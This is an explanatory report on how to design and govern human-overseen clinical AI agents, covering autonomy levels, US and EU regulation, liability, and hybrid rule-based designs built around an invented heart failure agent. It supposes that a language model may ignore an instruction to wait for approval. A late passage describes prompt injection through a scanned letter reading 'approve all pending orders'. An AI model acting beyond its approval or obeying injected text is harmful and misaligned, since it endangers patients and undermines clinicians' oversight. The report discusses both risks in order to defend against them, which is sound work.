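# Human-in-the-loop AI agents in healthcare: how to design them and how reliable they must be

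## Clinical AI agents and the reasons for keeping a clinician in charge

A clinical AI agent is an AI system that works on a care task over several steps and can use tools or take actions as well as answer questions. It might read a patient's record, order a blood test, wait for the result and then propose a new dose. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to software that clinics already use. In almost all cases, a doctor or nurse approves the agent's actions, can stop them, or checks them later.

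Computers advised clinicians long before AI agents existed. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes early systems that applied if-then rules written by experts and showed a warning when a rule fired. Machine learning then brought risk scores and image readings. These were often more accurate, but each was still a single prediction, and a person decided what to do about it. An agent can go on to take further steps after making a prediction.

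### One task, from message to prescription

Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs, shows why people want such a system. Treatment uses four classes of medicine. A clinician has to introduce them and raise the doses gradually over months, checking kidney function, other blood results and blood pressure at each step. About 7.7 million Americans live with the condition, and in major registries only about 1 percent of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four classes, according to *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson, 2026). These figures come from an announcement by a company that is building a product to close this gap. But the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government research funder, also lists delayed dose changes among the avoidable failures of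 heart care.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic runs an agent that talks with heart failure patients at home, reads their records and proposes medication changes. On Monday evening, a 71-year-old woman writes that her ankles have swollen and her shoes feel tight.

A prediction tool would take her data and return a number, say a 20 percent risk of a hospital stay within a month. Somebody would then have to notice the number. A chatbot would tell her that swelling can mean fluid is building up and that she should ring the clinic. Both outputs might be right, and on Tuesday her prescription would be the same as on Monday. The agent goes further:

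1. It asks whether she is short of breath lying down and whether she has missed any tablets. She says no to both.
2. It reads her home scale and blood pressure cuff. She has gained 2 kg in five days, and her pressure is 124/76.
3. It opens her record and finds that she takes 40 mg a day of furosemide, a medicine that makes the body shed water. Her last blood test was seven weeks ago.
4. It drafts a plan to double the furosemide for three days.
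5. The clinic's written rules forbid that change without a potassium and kidney result from the past two weeks, so the software blocks the draft. The agent books a blood test for Tuesday.
6. On Wednesday the results come back normal. The agent takes up its plan again and sends it to a clinician with the readings attached.
7. The clinician approves, the pharmacy receives the new prescription, and the agent schedules a check of her weight for Saturday.

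Dinc and Ardic sort this kind of behaviour into planning, action, reflection and memory. Breaking "deal with the swelling" into steps is planning, booking the test is action, revising the draft after the block is reflection, and resuming on Wednesday depends on memory. In a short narrative review later the same year, Ardic (2026) no longer treated memory as essential, and described human oversight as a safeguard for clinical use, separate from the agent's capabilities. The agent would still run if a clinic removed the approval in step 7, so someone has to decide to keep it and defend that decision.

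### Where the clinician can stand

Step 7 puts a human in the loop, meaning that a named person must approve the agent's action before it takes effect. This narrow definition is more useful than the looser one people often use, which covers any arrangement with a human nearby, because when approval is required, a bad proposal does no harm if the clinician notices the mistake. However, every change has to wait for someone, and a large clinic may get more proposals than its nurses can read properly.

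The clinician could instead watch the agent as it acts and be able to stop it. The extra furosemide would then go through on Wednesday unless someone intervened, perhaps because a low blood pressure reading had set off an alarm. This works only if someone is watching and has time to intervene before the action causes harm. Some of the monitoring can be done by a supervisory agent, a second AI system that can stop the first agent's actions or send them to a clinician.

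In after-the-fact review, a clinician checks all or a sample of the agent's actions after they have taken effect. This is too late to help a patient who has already taken a wrong dose, but it may well protect later patients, because a pattern such as the agent misreading one brand of scale shows up only across many cases.

A clinic can mix these kinds of oversight, for example by approving dose changes one by one and auditing a sample of appointment bookings. Moving from approval to either of the others is still a large step. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) places a safety boundary between AI that suggests an action and AI that executes it under a human's nominal supervision. It adds that most academic medical centres wrote their governance rules for AI that only advises.

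### What agents do at the end of 2026

Physicians and health systems use AI mostly for paperwork. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February, found that 72 percent used at least one AI application in their practice. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39 percent. Only 17 percent used AI to assist with diagnosis, and none of these uses requires an agent. Health systems that do run agents use them for similar work. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes two US systems that use agents to automate administrative tasks inside the electronic record.

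Prescribing is further behind. *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), sorted products for high blood pressure by how much the clinician does. Most either displayed readings for a clinician to act on or recommended a change that a clinician had to approve. Outside pilots, systems rarely told patients to change a dose and involved clinicians only when a reading crossed a safety threshold. No product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked without oversight. An experiment in Utah goes further by having AI write prescriptions, and the federal government announced its support in June, according to Becker's *Physicians react to White House AI push*.

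Real agents similar to the invented heart failure agent are now being developed. In September 2026 ARPA-H named the teams for ADVOCATE, a four-year, $62.7 million programme. Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each develop an agent for heart failure patients between visits, and Stanford University will develop a supervisory agent. ARPA-H's call for proposals, *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), asked for agents that manage some prescriptions autonomously. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* describes the agents' work as clinical tasks that a cardiologist could do over the phone. The companies have 24 months from the award to submit their case to the FDA, so they may not do so until autumn 2028.

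Marketing claims go well beyond all this. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people in the United States who developed healthcare AI, installed it in clinics or used it with patients. The interviews took place between August and December 2025, lasted 45 to 60 minutes each and produced about 577 pages of transcript. The team analysed them using grounded theory, a method that derives categories from what interviewees say instead of testing a hypothesis set in advance.

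Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuous human oversight, and one clinical AI researcher called them "0% autonomous", but vendors advertise autonomous clinical reasoning. The successes participants could name were note-taking, billing, insurance approvals, and decision support that a clinician signs off. One assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that send current into the brain, cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, and the clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. Participants did not agree on what "agentic" means. Developers meant planning and tool use, while people closer to the clinic meant automating a workflow with concrete steps.

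The central finding is believable, and PHTI's sorting of products supports it. But interviews with twenty people, some of them recruited through other interviewees, can't establish how common anything is. The study included few frontline clinicians with little exposure to AI and no observation of systems at work. Its evidence for the marketing side of the comparison is a handful of vendor pages, not a systematic sample. The paper also describes autonomy in deployment as "decreasing", which a single round of interviews can't show.

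### Accuracy, reliability and designs that people can check

One of those interviewees, a hospital's chief data scientist, asked a group of cooperating agents which clinical trials a particular patient could join. The agents sometimes found four trials and sometimes none. This is a failure of reliability, which is how consistently a system performs its task correctly across repeated runs, patients and conditions. Reliability is easy to confuse with accuracy, the average share of answers that are right.

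Two agents can have the same average accuracy but differ in how predictable their errors are. Suppose each chooses the right dose 90 percent of the time, and each is run five times on the same 100 patients. Agent A gets the same 90 patients right and the same 10 wrong on every run. Agent B has a random 10 percent chance of error for each patient on each run, so it is right all five times for only about 59 patients (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If A's ten failures all have kidney disease, the clinic can discover this and stop using A for such patients. B's errors give the clinic no group to exclude, and a correct dose on one run is weak evidence that the next will be correct. Consistency alone is not enough, though, because A gives its ten patients the wrong dose every time.

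Many designers respond with a hybrid agent, which combines a learned model, usually a language model, with explicit rules or other checkable components. In the example, step 5 was carried out by a rule layer, which checks each proposed action against written clinical rules and can block it. Updoc's design for ADVOCATE has such a layer, written by clinicians. Atman says its design goes further and keeps all clinical decisions out of the language model. Fixed rules give the same output for the same input, which removes B's problem in the decisions they cover. But if the language model wrongly records "no breathlessness" when the patient reported breathlessness, the agent will apply the rules correctly to false information.

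Clinicians also ask for interpretability, the degree to which a person can see and check how a system reached its output. The approval at step 7 is meaningful only if the clinician can check the proposal. This takes about a minute when the system shows the patient's weights, the blood results and the rule that applied, but a clinician who sees only "furosemide 80 mg" has to trust it or redo the work.

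### Why medicine keeps a clinician in charge

Some harm is irreversible. Atman's chief medical officer said in the announcement Hodson carried that a single wrong adjustment in heart failure can send a patient to the emergency department with raised potassium, kidney injury or a disturbed heart rhythm. The time available to correct an error matters as much as its severity. The chief data scientist in the interviews thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where follow-up allows a correction, but unacceptable in an emergency room. Heart failure care at home falls between the two, because a dangerous potassium level may cause harm before the next weight check on Saturday. Of all the reasons for oversight, the risk of irreversible harm most directly supports requiring approval before the agent acts.

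Records are also incomplete. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that 21 language models did better with comprehensive clinical information but did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. The woman with swollen ankles may be taking supermarket ibuprofen, which makes the body retain fluid and is not in her file. A clinician reading only the file would miss it too, so gaps in the record justify a human reviewer only if that person knows the patient or calls to ask.

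Patients vary more than the cases in test sets. One imaging researcher told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that the cases in public datasets are hand-picked and leave out outliers, and that systems trained on them perform disastrously in real practice. Written rules have a similar weakness because they cover only the cases that someone foresaw.

Errors may also surface late. A wrong entry in a medical history can remain for years and affect many later decisions. Evaluations rarely run long enough to detect this. In an earlier meta-analysis by much of the same team, 83 percent of evaluations of AI agents measured technical correctness and 5 percent measured behaviour over time. Approving an action when it is taken does little to catch a mistake that nobody can see yet, which is a reason to review actions afterwards.

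These reasons all concern patient safety, and good evidence about a particular agent could weaken any of them. The demand that someone answer for the decision is a different kind of reason. Under US malpractice law, as Aránguiz Dias and colleagues summarise it, physicians are liable whether they followed harmful AI advice or ignored helpful advice. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues, 2026) reports similar expectations from interviews with 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany, who thought they could delegate actions to an agent but would keep the responsibility. "In the end it's still me who is responsible," one physician said. They also expected that checking the agent would become a new task in itself. Agents were not yet part of their work, so these views were mostly predictions.

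Professional authority and liability are also reasons to keep a clinician in charge. In the AMA survey, 85 percent of physicians wanted to be consulted about, or responsible for, the adoption of AI in their practice, and clear liability rules were among their top regulatory priorities. A hospital that fears lawsuits has reason to want a clinician's signature on every dose change. But the signature protects the patient only if the clinician had the time and information to catch mistakes, and reviewers often miss them.

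Oversight can also harm patients, and this is the best argument for loosening it. If a clinician must approve every dose change, some patients will stay on doses that are too low because no clinician is free. Participants in the PHTI workshop wanted agents judged against the care people get now, and only one in four American adults with high blood pressure has it under control. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. ARPA-H argues in its call for proposals that, with clinicians in short supply, a more autonomous agent is more likely to make a difference at scale.

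That argument gives a fair standard of comparison but doesn't show that any agent meets it. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents and found that they relied mostly on public benchmarks, simulated settings, old patient data and small panels of experts. Without more trials in routine care, it is hard to know whether patients are worse off waiting for a clinician's approval or going without it.

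## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

A clinic that mixes approval with looser kinds of oversight has to decide, action by action, what the agent may do alone.

### Five levels of authority

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale for doing this. Their viewpoint article appeared in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in November. The levels are theirs, and the examples come from the invented clinic:

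- A0, informational support: the agent charts the patient's weight over the past month.
- A1, advisory decision support: it suggests that the furosemide dose may be too low, and a clinician who agrees writes the prescription.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: it prepares the prescription, ready to send, and a clinician authorises it for this patient.
- A3, bounded delegated action: it books Tuesday's blood test by itself, within limits that the clinic set beforehand.
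- A4, adaptive autonomous management: it runs the patient's heart failure medicines for months and changes the plan as the patient responds.

Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary, because at A2 the agent starts to prepare orders that the clinic's software can carry out. A clinician still decides, but can confirm a prepared order just by seeing nothing wrong with it, without having to choose the drug, the dose and the number of days as they would when writing a prescription. Liu and Liu therefore want the authorisation to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, a standard that signing a batch of orders at once would not meet.

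The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. Beyond it, the agent acts without anyone approving the individual case at the time. A clinician made the decision weeks earlier, when writing the limits for a type of patient. If those limits overlook something about the woman with swollen ankles, nobody checks her case before she takes the tablet. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* puts its critical transition in the same place, where the system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated actions. Both scales are conceptual proposals, and Liu and Liu say that independent researchers still have to test whether different people would give the same action the same level.

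Each autonomy level applies to a specific task and action within a particular workflow, so a vendor who advertises "an A2 agent" hasn't said which tasks and actions the level covers. An action can stay at A1 or A2 permanently, however well the agent performs.

### Four tests for placing an action

Severity is the worst credible result of an error, which may be much worse than the usual result. Most patients who took too much furosemide for three days would notice little except more frequent urination. A few would become dehydrated, develop kidney injury or lose enough potassium to disturb the heart's rhythm. The clinic has to base the agent's permission on the harm to those few.

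An action can become harder to reverse as it proceeds. A clinician can withdraw a prescription before the pharmacy hands over the tablets, and can still tell the patient not to take them afterward. Once she has swallowed them, clinicians can only treat the effects. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* concludes that human oversight matters most before high-consequence or irreversible actions.

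The chance of noticing an error in time depends on how quickly the harm develops and what the next check can detect. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the variable that matters for safety. Its example is an agent that asks an insurer to approve a treatment. Although the task looks administrative, the agent interprets clinical data and submits the result on the hospital's behalf, so an error reaches an outside system before anyone at the hospital sees it. In the heart failure case, the Saturday weight check would show if the extra furosemide had done too little, but it could not detect low potassium. Adding a blood test on Friday could detect it, making the dose change safer without making the agent more accurate.

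Data quality is the remaining test, and the only one that must be applied each time the agent acts. An action that is reasonable with fresh blood results and a confirmed medicines list can be reckless without them. The 2 kg gain might be real, or the woman might have weighed herself in winter boots. Her medicines list might omit the ibuprofen she bought at the supermarket.

An agent's accuracy is not enough to decide whether it may act without approval, because some errors do more harm than others. In a hypothetical case, an agent handles 500 blood test bookings and 500 dose increases a month and gets 2 percent of each wrong. The ten wrong bookings send ten people on a wasted trip. If follow-up catches seven of the ten wrong doses before they do damage, three patients a month are still harmed.

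*Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care* (Liu and Liu, 2026), which covers AI that acts physically, in surgery or in moving patients, treats competence as necessary but not sufficient for authority. The authority an agent can have also depends on whether people could detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse it or treat its effects, and keep its consequences within bounds. Where an action fails those criteria, the hospital should restrict it, redesign it or refuse it. By contrast, a rule based only on the product of error rate, share of errors missed and size of the harm could permit a sufficiently accurate agent to do anything.

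That approach carries over to medicines fairly well, since a swallowed tablet is also a physical intervention, but the framework still needs empirical testing. A gate is also safer when nobody can measure a rare error rate precisely. But it accounts only for the harm of acting. If a patient's blood pressure collapses on a Friday night and no clinician is free until Monday, waiting is also dangerous, so the clinic has to include that harm when it rates severity.

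### Six actions of the heart failure agent

The table shows how the invented clinic might place six actions. Another clinic could reasonably disagree with some of the rows.

| Action | Harm if wrong | Can the clinic undo it? | Will someone notice in time? | Data it depends on | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a note of the patient's messages | Low at first, but a false entry can persist | Yes, until a clinician signs | Only if the clinician compares it with the messages | The conversation | A0 |
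| Suggest causes of the swelling | Moderate, if it misleads the clinician | Yes | Probably, since the clinician can think of other causes | The record, often incomplete | A1 |
| Book a blood test | Low: a wasted trip | Yes | Almost certainly | Date of the last test | A3 |
| Renew an unchanged prescription | Moderate, or high if the drug should have stopped | Until the patient takes it | Doubtful, because nothing looks different | Medicines list, recent blood results | A2 |
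| Pause a tablet after a high potassium result | Moderate, and delay may be worse | Mostly, by restarting | Yes, with a repeat test | One result, which a damaged sample can distort | A2, with an urgent call |
| Raise the furosemide dose | High | Only in part | Not without another blood test | Weight, blood pressure, blood results, full medicines list | A2 |

Booking the test is easy to classify. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, a paper on kidney care, likewise lets agents watch laboratory values and identify missing tests automatically, within limits that the institution sets. The note is harder to classify because its level depends on how it is used. It is A0 if it is only a summary for the clinician to read, but A2 if one click files it in the record, because the agent has then prepared an executable action.

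Clinicians would probably disagree most about whether the agent may pause a tablet. Some would put this at A3 because stopping a drug feels cautious and a patient with dangerous potassium would not have to wait for a callback. But the patient may need the drug, and the test result may be false. A3 offers little benefit if the clinic can guarantee a callback within an hour. A clinic that cannot might let the agent pause a single dose, pending a repeat test, and keep longer pauses at A2.

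The table lists no actions at A4. Tests for single actions work poorly at that level because the agent would choose which actions to combine and over what period. The table also omits the agent's daily decisions that certain messages need no clinician. Nobody approves these decisions, so they are in effect A3 actions, and a clinic that lists only the orders the agent places will never classify them.

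Liu and Liu suggest recording the results in an automation scope of practice, modelled on the documents that define what a nurse or pharmacist may do. An entry for the blood test might let the agent book a potassium and kidney test for enrolled adults whose last result is more than two weeks old, no more than twice a month, and never for patients on dialysis. The entry should also state when the agent may do less. For example, if the link to the laboratory fails, the agent can no longer tell how old a result is, so it goes back to suggesting tests instead of booking them.

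The software has to enforce these limits. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls for explicit action permissions and a fixed list of tools the agent may use. An agent at A2 for dose changes needs a tool that puts a draft in the clinician's queue, but should have no tool that sends a prescription to the pharmacy. Telling the language model to wait for approval is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may not follow the instruction.

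### What the American Medical Association wants

The AMA published a governance framework for clinical agents in October 2026. Its four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). They are based on the principle that an agent must be supported by evidence and keep performing well to carry out clinical functions.

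The invented clinic can quickly set rules for the blood test. The agent may book one kind of test for patients with an old result, and the cardiologist who signed these limits is responsible for them. Responsibility is harder to assign for raising a dose. The clinic can still name the task and the patients, but if the agent misreads a patient's weight, the cardiologist, the hospital and the developer each have grounds to blame the others.

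The association's June policy is stricter about who is in charge. AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker, according to the AMA's announcement. But the delegates also told the association to seek laws for autonomous and semiautonomous tools, including tools that prescribe. Henry lists the conditions in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The tools must work within a physician-led team, at the treating physician's direction, and respect continuity of care. They must also have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective, follow the relevant regulations, including those on liability and documentation, and comply with the AMA's existing AI policy.

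These positions could conflict, for example if good trials showed that an agent adjusts furosemide more safely than an overstretched clinic does. The October principle would support giving the agent more authority, but the June policy would still require a treating physician to direct it. An A3 permission could arguably satisfy both if the patient's own physician had adopted the limits. The AMA's policies do not bind hospitals. It represents the people whose authority is at stake, which is a reason to examine its arguments closely but not to dismiss them.

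### US device law

Congress exempted some decision-support software from medical device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals from measuring devices. It must work with medical information and give its recommendations to a health care professional. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and must not be meant to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation where only one option makes clinical sense, but the professional must still be able to review the basis.

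An A1 suggestion to a cardiologist that shows the weights, the blood results and the rule has a fair chance of qualifying for the exemption. A message telling the patient to take an extra tablet does not, because the exemption covers only recommendations to professionals. Congress assumed a reader trained to judge the reasoning and reject it, which the woman with swollen ankles is not. A dose change at A3 is not exempt either, because no professional reviews it before it takes effect. The stream of readings from her scale and cuff may also be an obstacle if the FDA treats it as a signal.

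A function that loses the exemption can still be sold legally, but it falls under the FDA's device rules, which may require the agency's clearance first. Appointment scheduling generally falls outside these rules because the same Act exempts administrative software. One agent can therefore contain both regulated and unregulated functions, which is another reason to classify actions rather than products.

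The exemption depends on whether the developer designed the software for independent review, even though a busy clinician may never review it. Clinicians may also soon have less information to review. From December 28, certified health record systems will no longer have to disclose how a predictive tool was built or how it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post about a draft state law.

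### Licensing

An agent cleared by the FDA may still not be allowed to prescribe, because states decide who may practise medicine and reserve diagnosis and prescribing for licensed people. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* names these state limits as a main legal concern about Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, which runs under a state agreement that relaxes certain rules. Other states have used existing law against AI companies. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* reports that Pennsylvania brought an action against Character.AI for the unauthorised practice of medicine after a chatbot claimed to be a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number.

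States are taking different approaches to clinical AI. Maine now bars mental health professionals from using AI to make treatment decisions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A bill in the Iowa Legislature would create a licence for companies that run clinical AI services. In November the AMA adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician (AMA, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*). The Federation of State Medical Boards has since called for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses or renews prescriptions. Its recommendations could have major implications for developers if state boards adopt them, according to Landi (2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*).

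For the invented clinic, the delegation boundary matters most here. At A2 a licensed clinician issues the prescription, so licensing is barely an issue. At A3 someone has to explain whose licence covers the prescription. A nurse can often act under a physician's standing order, but whether software can do the same is unsettled.

Utah's draft law, which the state's AI office posted on November 24, distinguishes three kinds of AI systems. Assistive systems wait for a clinician's decision, directive systems act first under an approved protocol, and a third kind diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. Under the draft, only assistive systems could operate without a special state agreement.

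The draft also defines meaningful review strictly. A licensed clinician must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or confirming only that a form is complete does not count. Neither does an arrangement in which the action goes ahead unless a clinician stops it, or review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information. A clinic that designs an A2 workflow but understaffs it could therefore be running something closer to A3 in law.

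### Oversight duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the supplier of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) report in *The EU AI Act* that most clinical AI tools count as high-risk. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny), override an output and stop the system.

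Article 26 requires the hospital to use the system as instructed and to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep its logs and make sure that the input data it controls are representative. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. In an EU study cited by Dennstädt and colleagues, only 26 percent of hospital representatives felt ready.

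Neither article requires a clinician to approve every action. The Act ties oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context, so an A3 permission might comply if a competent person monitors the agent and can stop it. That arrangement would not count as review under Utah's draft. A European clinic must also satisfy the Medical Device Regulation, which governs clinical safety and performance.

Dennstädt and colleagues say the high-risk duties apply from August 2026. The Act as adopted in 2024 set that date for a list of sensitive uses, such as emergency triage, but gave AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment until August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the device deadline to as late as August 2028. A hospital signing a contract should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act, not from a compliance guide.

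### Who is liable when a clinician approves an error

Suppose the agent proposes 80 mg of furosemide for a woman but attaches another patient's potassium result. A clinician approves the dose, and the woman is hospitalized. In an ordinary US malpractice case, the main issue would be whether a reasonable clinician would have noticed the wrong result.

Utah's draft would presume that the clinician met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error, though the patient's lawyer could try to prove otherwise. The presumption could therefore depend on whether the other patient's name was on the screen. It would not protect the hospital or the developer. If the agent acted before any review, whoever controlled it could face a malpractice claim as a health care provider would, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one controller. The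 draft leaves open whether a hospital that configures an agent counts as a controller.

The presumption weakens as the screen displays more evidence, because the clinician could reasonably have detected more errors. A sparse screen would therefore protect the clinician better from liability, but it would make the patient less safe. The hospital would still risk liability for choosing and configuring such a system, which may be enough to discourage it.

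Juries may also push clinicians to agree with an AI. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3 percent sided with the patient, compared with 72.9 percent when an AI had flagged the bleed. The figure fell to 48.8 percent when participants also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In a second study, about 75 percent sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. These results suggest that overruling an agent carries legal risk, but the mock cases were about ignoring a correct warning, so they do not show how a jury would treat someone who approved a wrong dose.

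Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, object to the whole arrangement of having a clinician approve the system's recommendations. They argue that the clinician absorbs unwanted liability, as a heat sink draws heat out of a machine, while having little control over how the system reached its recommendation. They compare this with crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot handed back control less than a second before impact, leaving the driver formally in charge but with no time to act.

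The legal argument concerns England and Wales, where a negligence claim against the clinician is simpler than the alternatives. A product liability claim requires the patient to prove a defect in an opaque system, and software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The hospital usually pays because employers are legally responsible for their staff, but only if the clinician is found to be at fault. The clinician can seek a contribution from the developer, though the developer's contract may exclude this.

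The pattern may extend beyond the courts. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 articles, reports evidence that people working with AI tend to take responsibility for failures, while the system as a whole gets credit for successes. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that oversight needs real competence and independence, not just the formal presence of a human.

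The objection is right about approvals that a clinician has no real chance to refuse. It is less convincing against approval in general, because a clinician who can check a proposal and refuse it controls the dose. Utah's definition of meaningful review tries to separate these cases. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) covers the AMA's own proposal for dividing responsibility among the parties.

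Lawton and colleagues would rather have the agent predict the result of each option than recommend one, so that the clinician and patient make the choice. For the woman with swollen ankles, that might mean showing her expected weight and potassium at 40, 60 and 80 mg. Having made the decision, the clinician could more fairly be held responsible for it. But this would move the dose change from A2 back to A1, and each decision would take more of the clinician's time, which the clinic bought the agent to save.

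## Combining a language model with clinical rules

A clinic that keeps dose changes at A2 needs software that holds the agent to A2 whatever the language model writes. A hybrid agent divides the work so that the language model never has the authority to place an order.

### What passes between the parts

In the invented clinic, the division looks like this:

| Part | Takes in | Passes on | Authority to act |
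|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | The patient's messages, facts from the record | Replies to the patient, proposed actions on a fixed form | None over orders |
| Retrieval | A query | Test results, medicines, guideline passages | None, it can only read |
| Calculators | Numbers, such as age and a creatinine result | A computed value, such as kidney function | None |
| Rule layer | The form, plus values straight from the record | Pass or block, with the rule that decided it | Blocks any action, releases A3 actions |
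| Clinician | A2 proposals that passed, with the evidence | Approval, correction or refusal | Releases A2 actions |
| Log | A copy of everything above | A dated trail | None |

When a proposed blood test passes the rule layer, the agent can book it without further approval at A3, but at A2 the proposal only goes into the clinician's queue.

The model has to fill in a form because code cannot check free text against a limit. "Perhaps go up a little on her water tablet" gives no specific drug or dose to check, so the form needs fields for the drug, the current dose and the new dose. The rule layer should also fetch the potassium result directly from the laboratory system. If it relied on the figure in the model's form, it could not detect that the model had misread the result.

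Retrieving information from a patient's record is mostly a database lookup. Searching guidelines is harder because the software has to find the right passage among thousands. *The Agentic Shift* (2026), a course blog from University College London, describes a typical method in which the software cuts each guideline into passages of a few hundred words, searches them by both meaning and keyword, and merges the results. Searching by meaning alone can return a passage that resembles the right one but differs in its facts. For example, a query about spironolactone for heart failure might return advice on spironolactone for high blood pressure, which has different dose limits.

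*The Agentic Shift* objects to using a second language model to check the first, because language models tend to agree with confident text from other models and a plausible error may get past both. A lookup in a drug-interaction database doesn't have this weakness.

Security is another reason to keep authority away from the model. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how text that an agent reads can hijack it, because a language model does not reliably separate data from instructions. The survey recommends filtering incoming data, testing the plan against fixed constraints, putting permission gates on tools, and keeping logs that reveal tampering. If a scanned letter contains the words "approve all pending orders", a model with no login for the prescribing system can't approve them, though it could still file a bad proposal or mislead the patient.

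The log has to record the final order, the versions of the model and the rules, the passages that retrieval returned, each value with its date, and what the clinician decided. Otherwise, after an accident, nobody can work out whether the model, the data or the rule was at fault.

### A potassium of 5.6

Three weeks after the swelling, the agent reviews the same woman's spironolactone. This medicine helps people with heart failure live longer, but it makes the kidneys hold on to potassium. She takes 25 mg a day, and the model proposes 50 mg.

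The clinic took its limits from the 2022 heart failure guideline of the American Heart Association, the American College of Cardiology and the Heart Failure Society of America. The guideline recommends this class of drug when potassium is below 5.0 mmol/L and estimated kidney filtration is above 30 mL/min/1.73 m². It recommends stopping the drug if potassium cannot be kept below 5.5 mmol/L. The clinic itself decided to apply the 5.0 limit to every dose increase as well as to the first prescription.

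1. The model fills in the form: spironolactone, from 25 to 50 mg, because the patient is below the target dose and her blood pressure allows it.
2. The rule layer fetches her latest potassium, which is 5.6 from yesterday's sample.
3. Because 5.6 is above 5.0, the rule layer blocks the increase and returns the value and the rule to the model.
4. Because 5.6 is also above 5.5, a separate rule sends the case to a clinician with an urgent call and a draft order to pause the tablet.
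5. The log stores the proposal, the block and the call.

The model can rephrase its reasons as often as it likes, and the comparison of 5.6 with 5.0 will come out the same.

Now suppose a hospital in another county did yesterday's test, and the result arrived as a scanned letter. The newest potassium in the clinic's laboratory table is 4.6, from seven weeks ago. The clinic's furosemide rule has a two-week age limit for results, but nobody copied that limit into the spironolactone rule. Since 4.6 is below 5.0, the order passes and appears in the clinician's queue with a tick beside "potassium". The patient's potassium is still 5.6, and doubling the dose could push it high enough to disturb her heart rhythm. The tick may even make an error more likely if the clinician would otherwise have looked for the result.

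Adding the two-week limit fixes this case, but it does not help if the software that imports outside results stamps them with the import date, because a seven-week-old value could then carry Monday's date. The rule has to use the date the blood was drawn and block the order when that date is missing.

### What the rules miss

Besides old results, the rules can receive false inputs that the language model itself creates. Shrestha (2026), who writes for a consultancy that takes medical software through FDA clearance, argues in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* that once fixed code computes the dose, the greatest risk from the language model is that it extracts the wrong facts. If the woman says she is "up four" and means pounds, but the model records kilograms, a gain of 1.8 kg becomes one of 4 kg, and every later rule uses the wrong number. Shrestha recommends confirming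 entries with the patient, standardising units, and handing over the case when an answer is ambiguous. If the patient's scale can send readings directly, that would be better still.

Omitted actions are harder to catch because the rule layer tests only what the model proposes. If the model treats "a bit more tired than usual" as small talk and proposes nothing, the rules have nothing to test. The clinic needs separate daily checks of patient records that don't depend on the model's output. One could list every patient on spironolactone with a potassium above 5.5, and another could list patients who are below their target dose and have had no proposal for a month.

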